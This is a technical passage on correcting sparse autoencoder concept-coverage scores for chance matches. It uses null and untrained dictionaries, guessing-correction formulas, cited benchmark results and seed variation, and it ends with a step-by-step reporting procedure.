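Many researchers will have only a fixed threshold and one null dictionary. Suppose a dictionary is credited with 600 of 1,000 concepts, and the null dictionary, which has the same width, with 250. Subtraction gives 350 concepts, or 35 percentage points.

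This is a fair measure of the dictionary's lead over the null, but it probably understates how many concepts the dictionary learned. All 1,000 concepts gave the null a chance to be lucky. The trained dictionary can have chance matches only among the concepts it did not learn. If $\pi$ is the share of concepts it learned and $q$ is the share of unlearned concepts that pass by chance, its coverage $C$ should be

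$$C = \pi + (1-\pi)\,q \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{C-q}{1-q} = \frac{0.60-0.25}{1-0.25} = 0.47$$

The dictionary would then have learned about 467 concepts. A quarter of the other 533, or about 133, would pass by chance, which brings the total to 600. So about 22% of the credits would be false. Examiners use the same formula to correct multiple-choice tests for guessing. A student who gets 60% on a test with four options per question presumably knew 47% of the answers and guessed some of the rest correctly.

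The formula assumes that every unlearned concept has the same probability of passing by chance, which does not hold for rare concepts. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 concepts are rare, and the null matches 210 of these but only 40 of the other 700. The trained dictionary matches 220 rare concepts and 380 others. The totals are still 250 and 600, but applying the formula to each group separately gives 33 learned concepts among the rare ones and 361 among the rest. The total is then 394 learned concepts and 206 false credits, compared with 467 and 133 when the groups are pooled.

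In an extreme case, every null dictionary matches the same 250 concepts. Random alignment can come close to this for concepts that lie along high-variance directions. If the trained dictionary also matches all 250, the comparison is evidence of learning for only the other 350 concepts it matches. Whether it learned the 250 remains unknown, so the number of concepts learned could be anywhere from 350 to 600. Researchers should therefore compare the lists of matched concepts as well as the totals.

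Concept-specific thresholds largely solve this problem because they set the chance rate to the same value, say 5%, for every concept. If 480 of the 1,000 concepts passed their thresholds, the formula would give (0.48 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 45%.

The formula also assumes that every learned concept passes. If only a share $s$ of them do, the denominator becomes $s-q$. With $s = 0.8$, the original figures imply 636 learned concepts, of which 509 pass, and 91 false credits. Epidemiologists make the same adjustment when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases. But $s$ is unknown here, and it is surely lower for rare concepts. Planting artificial latents of known quality among the real ones would give a rough estimate of $s$.

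A trained dictionary can also produce errors that are rare in random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* points out that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all match one latent for yellow. This adds three concepts to the coverage score, although the dictionary may have learned only the colour. No random baseline corrects for this, but reporting the number of distinct matched latents would reveal it.

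### Corrected scores at different widths

The same benchmark, from June 2026, builds a correction into its main score. It first finds the best match for each of 312 labelled attributes of birds, or for each of the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The raw score is the average F1 of these matches. The corrected score, called ΔMATCHScore, subtracts the average F1 that an untrained SAE with random weights gets under the same matching rule:

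$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \overline{F_1}(\text{trained}) - \overline{F_1}(\text{untrained})$$

Some matches combine up to three latents. The procedure picks one latent, removes the positive images on which it fires, and looks for another that covers the rest. This is a larger search than one for single latents, so the baseline must apply the same rule to the untrained SAE. The benchmark apparently chooses and scores matches on the same images, so the baseline must also account for matches that arise by luck in that sample.

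Because the baseline rises steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents, the raw score overstates the coverage of wide dictionaries. After the correction, the best width for the bird attributes depended on the type of SAE. With embeddings from CLIP (a model trained on images and their captions) and up to three latents per match, the corrected score peaked at 256 latents for Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size), 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. For JumpReLU, it dipped at 256 and then rose up to 4,096. Beyond each peak, the raw score must have either fallen or risen by less than the untrained dictionary's score. On COCO, the corrected scores levelled off or kept rising, perhaps because everyday scenes are more varied than photographs of birds.

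ΔMATCHScore subtracts the baseline, so it can be at most 1 minus the baseline, and this maximum falls as dictionaries get wider. Rescaling would remove that small disadvantage for wide dictionaries. The corrected score can also be negative. When the researchers matched bird attributes to single latents by activation size instead of F1, the trained dictionaries scored below the untrained baseline. The correction is therefore specific to a matching rule, and a dictionary that does badly under one rule may do well under another.

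To check what the matched latents respond to, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted. They made 2,933 such pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs in which an object is removed from a COCO scene. Their second score, TAPAScore, is high if the latents matched to an added attribute switch on and those matched to a removed one switch off. It was near zero for untrained SAEs.

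The two scores diverged in wide dictionaries. For TopK on the bird images, ΔMATCHScore rose as the dictionary widened to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, TAPAScore eventually declined for three of the four SAE types even though matching had not become worse. The decline was milder with embeddings from another vision model, DINOv2, so it may depend on the vision model.

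Correlations between concepts may explain part of the divergence. The four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one of them had no visible ball and no label for one. Tennis and balls tend to appear together in the photographs, so a latent for tennis can beat any random baseline as a match for "sports ball", and correcting the coverage score for chance matches does not remove this kind of confound.

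### When the null scores as well as the dictionary

Sometimes the null does better than the trained dictionary. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict labelled concepts and then use these predictions to choose a class. Such a model has one direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ for each concept. "Coverage" in their paper is the share of these directions' total squared length that a dictionary can rebuild by adding its own directions with positive weights:

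$$\text{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ is the reconstruction of $\mathbf{v}_i$. Untrained TopK dictionaries had higher coverage than trained ones in all six combinations of image collection and vision model. The table shows two of these combinations. $R^2$ measures how well a linear regression on all the latents predicts the bottleneck model's concept activations. Alignment averages how closely individual latents match individual concepts in direction and activation.

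| Images and vision model | Dictionary | Coverage | $R^2$ | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| | Untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, ViT | Trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| | Untrained | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions are more spread out than learned ones. They found that random dictionaries could rebuild the trained directions well, but trained dictionaries could not rebuild the random ones well. These dictionaries have twice as many latents as the activations have dimensions. A theorem Wendel proved in 1962 implies that positive combinations of that many random directions have a 50% chance of reaching every vector in the space. With four times as many directions as dimensions, they are almost certain to do so. A penalty on the weights keeps the coverage of random dictionaries below 1,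 but a high score still gives very little information about particular concepts.

For the bird images and ResNet-50, the trained dictionary's coverage rose from 0.07 to 0.79 as its width grew from one to eight latents per dimension. Without the untrained control, a reader could easily mistake that rise for a large gain in learned concepts. Subtracting the control's coverage does not solve the problem. At two latents per dimension, the result is 0.25 − 0.65 = −0.40, and a dictionary cannot have learned a negative amount. If a random dictionary clearly beats a trained one, the researcher needs a different measure. Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading coverage only alongside the other measures.

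$R^2$ has a similar weakness on small collections. It reached 1.0000 for the bird images with ResNet-50 at four and eight latents per dimension, presumably because a linear fit with more latents than images can reproduce any set of values. That may also be why the untrained dictionary had such a high $R^2$ in the table.

In other cases, the null and the dictionary score the same on one task and very differently on the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to find the counterpart of a symbol in another system, such as the same theorem in two proof assistants (programs for writing and checking formal proofs). They ran Gemma-2-9B on each symbol in context, averaged the latents' activations, gave more weight to latents that fire on few symbols, and ranked the candidates by similarity. This tests whole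 patterns of latents, so the results are not coverage scores, but a coverage study could use the same control.

The control replaces the encoder with 131,072 random directions, the same number as in the SAE. It uses one threshold for all of them, set so that about as many latents are active per token as in the SAE (122.6 on average, compared with 127.8). Everything else stays the same. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first.

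| Task | SAE | Random dictionary | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# programs to other programming languages | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| Classes in the NELL database to DBpedia | 0.976 | 0.901 | 0.075 (0.032 to 0.121) |
| Arabic conference terms to English | 0.722 | 0.425 | 0.297 (0.245 to 0.351) |
| Theorems in Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.898 | 0.349 | 0.549 (0.500 to 0.596) |

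Programs in different languages often share variable names, and simple word matching did slightly better than the SAE on the C# task, so learned latents had little to add. Theorems in Lean 4 and HOL Light, by contrast, look very different. A score of 0.976 on the database task looks excellent, but a random dictionary scored 0.901, so most of that score requires no learned directions. Such a result should be reported alongside the random baseline.

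Before running the control, Yang and colleagues wrote that they would keep their main claim if the SAE was significantly ahead of the random dictionary in at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and revise it if the random dictionary was within noise of the SAE in eight or more. The SAE was ahead in 16 of the 17 comparisons they eventually ran. But its lead depended heavily on the extra weight given to rare latents. Without that weighting in either dictionary, the SAE scored below the random dictionary in 5 of 15 rows, including all three tasks that match foreign terms to English.

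The match in sparsity was also less exact than the averages suggest. The random dictionary had a median of 50 active latents per token, so a minority of tokens with very many must have pulled up its average. In addition, 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set the threshold. A fairer null would give each random latent its own threshold, so that its firing rate equals that of a trained latent. This might narrow some of the gaps, but probably not by much for a gap as large as 0.549.

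### Variation between training seeds

A null accounts for what an untrained dictionary would match, but not for the luck involved in training the real one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched latents by similarity across SAEs trained from different seeds. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, compared with only 30% in one with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

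Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was clearly described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 and did something unrelated. If the list of concepts being scored included this one, the dictionary from one seed would probably get credit for it and the other might not.

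Coverage should vary less than these percentages suggest, because a second dictionary may have a different latent that detects the same concept well enough. Rare concepts are again the most vulnerable to this variation. The least active latents in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were the most likely to appear under only one seed, and widening the dictionary reduced the overlap between seeds further. A wide dictionary's coverage of rare concepts therefore depends a good deal on the training seed, in addition to suffering from high chance scores and low power.

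Suppose five seeds give coverages of 600, 570, 615, 590 and 625 concepts. The average is 600, with a 95% interval of about 573 to 627. This interval matters for any claim about a width or a type of SAE. If one width covers 600 concepts and another covers 620, with only one seed each, the difference could easily be due to the starting weights. Someone who wants to use one particular dictionary can ignore the interval, because that dictionary's coverage does not depend on the other seeds.

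The researcher could also count every concept that at least one of the five dictionaries matches. That means searching five times as many latents, so the null has to be the number of concepts that at least one of five random dictionaries matches.

Disagreement between seeds can also indicate that training failed to find the right directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs*, using artificial activations with 768 dimensions and known directions. As the number of directions grew from 3,072 to 12,288, the average cosine between the true directions and those learned by TopK SAEs fell from 0.98 to 0.18. The closest of 12,288 random directions to any given target would have a cosine of about 0.14 with it, so the widest dictionaries had recovered almost nothing. Across all methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions.

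Their alternative drops the encoder and solves a separate optimisation problem for each input to decide which latents are active. On real vision and language models, it raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations, relative to the average of six kinds of SAE. This should make coverage more reproducible, although two dictionaries can agree and still both miss a concept.

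### A reporting procedure

A researcher can put these corrections together in the following order.

1. Fix the concept list and divide the labelled examples by document or image into a selection set, a validation set and a test set. Give the number of positives for each concept in each set. Before looking at any scores, set aside the concepts with too few positives for a useful latent to pass, and report them as untested instead of missing.
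2. Choose the null that fits the claim: random encoder directions for what the dictionary learned, or an SAE trained on a random network for what the model learned. Match the width, the firing rates and the number of latents that ever fire. Run the entire matching procedure on the null, including any choice of cut-off or combination of latents. If the null beats the trained dictionary overall, stop and find another measure.
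3. Set a threshold for each concept from its own null scores, under a rule chosen in advance. Add a minimum useful score, such as an AUROC of 0.75, to exclude matches that are significant but weak.
4. State the number of candidates searched, counting every layer, dictionary, seed, pooling method and cut-off, and how many distinct latents the final matches use.
5. Report the raw coverage, the null's coverage, the difference and the rescaled estimate, each with an interval. Resampling the concepts gives one kind of interval, provided that closely related concepts stay together. For the example of 600 and 250 credits, it would run from about 42% to 51% around the estimate of 47% if all the concepts were independent. For a claim about a type or width of SAE, repeat the whole procedure with several training seeds and give the spread between them as well.
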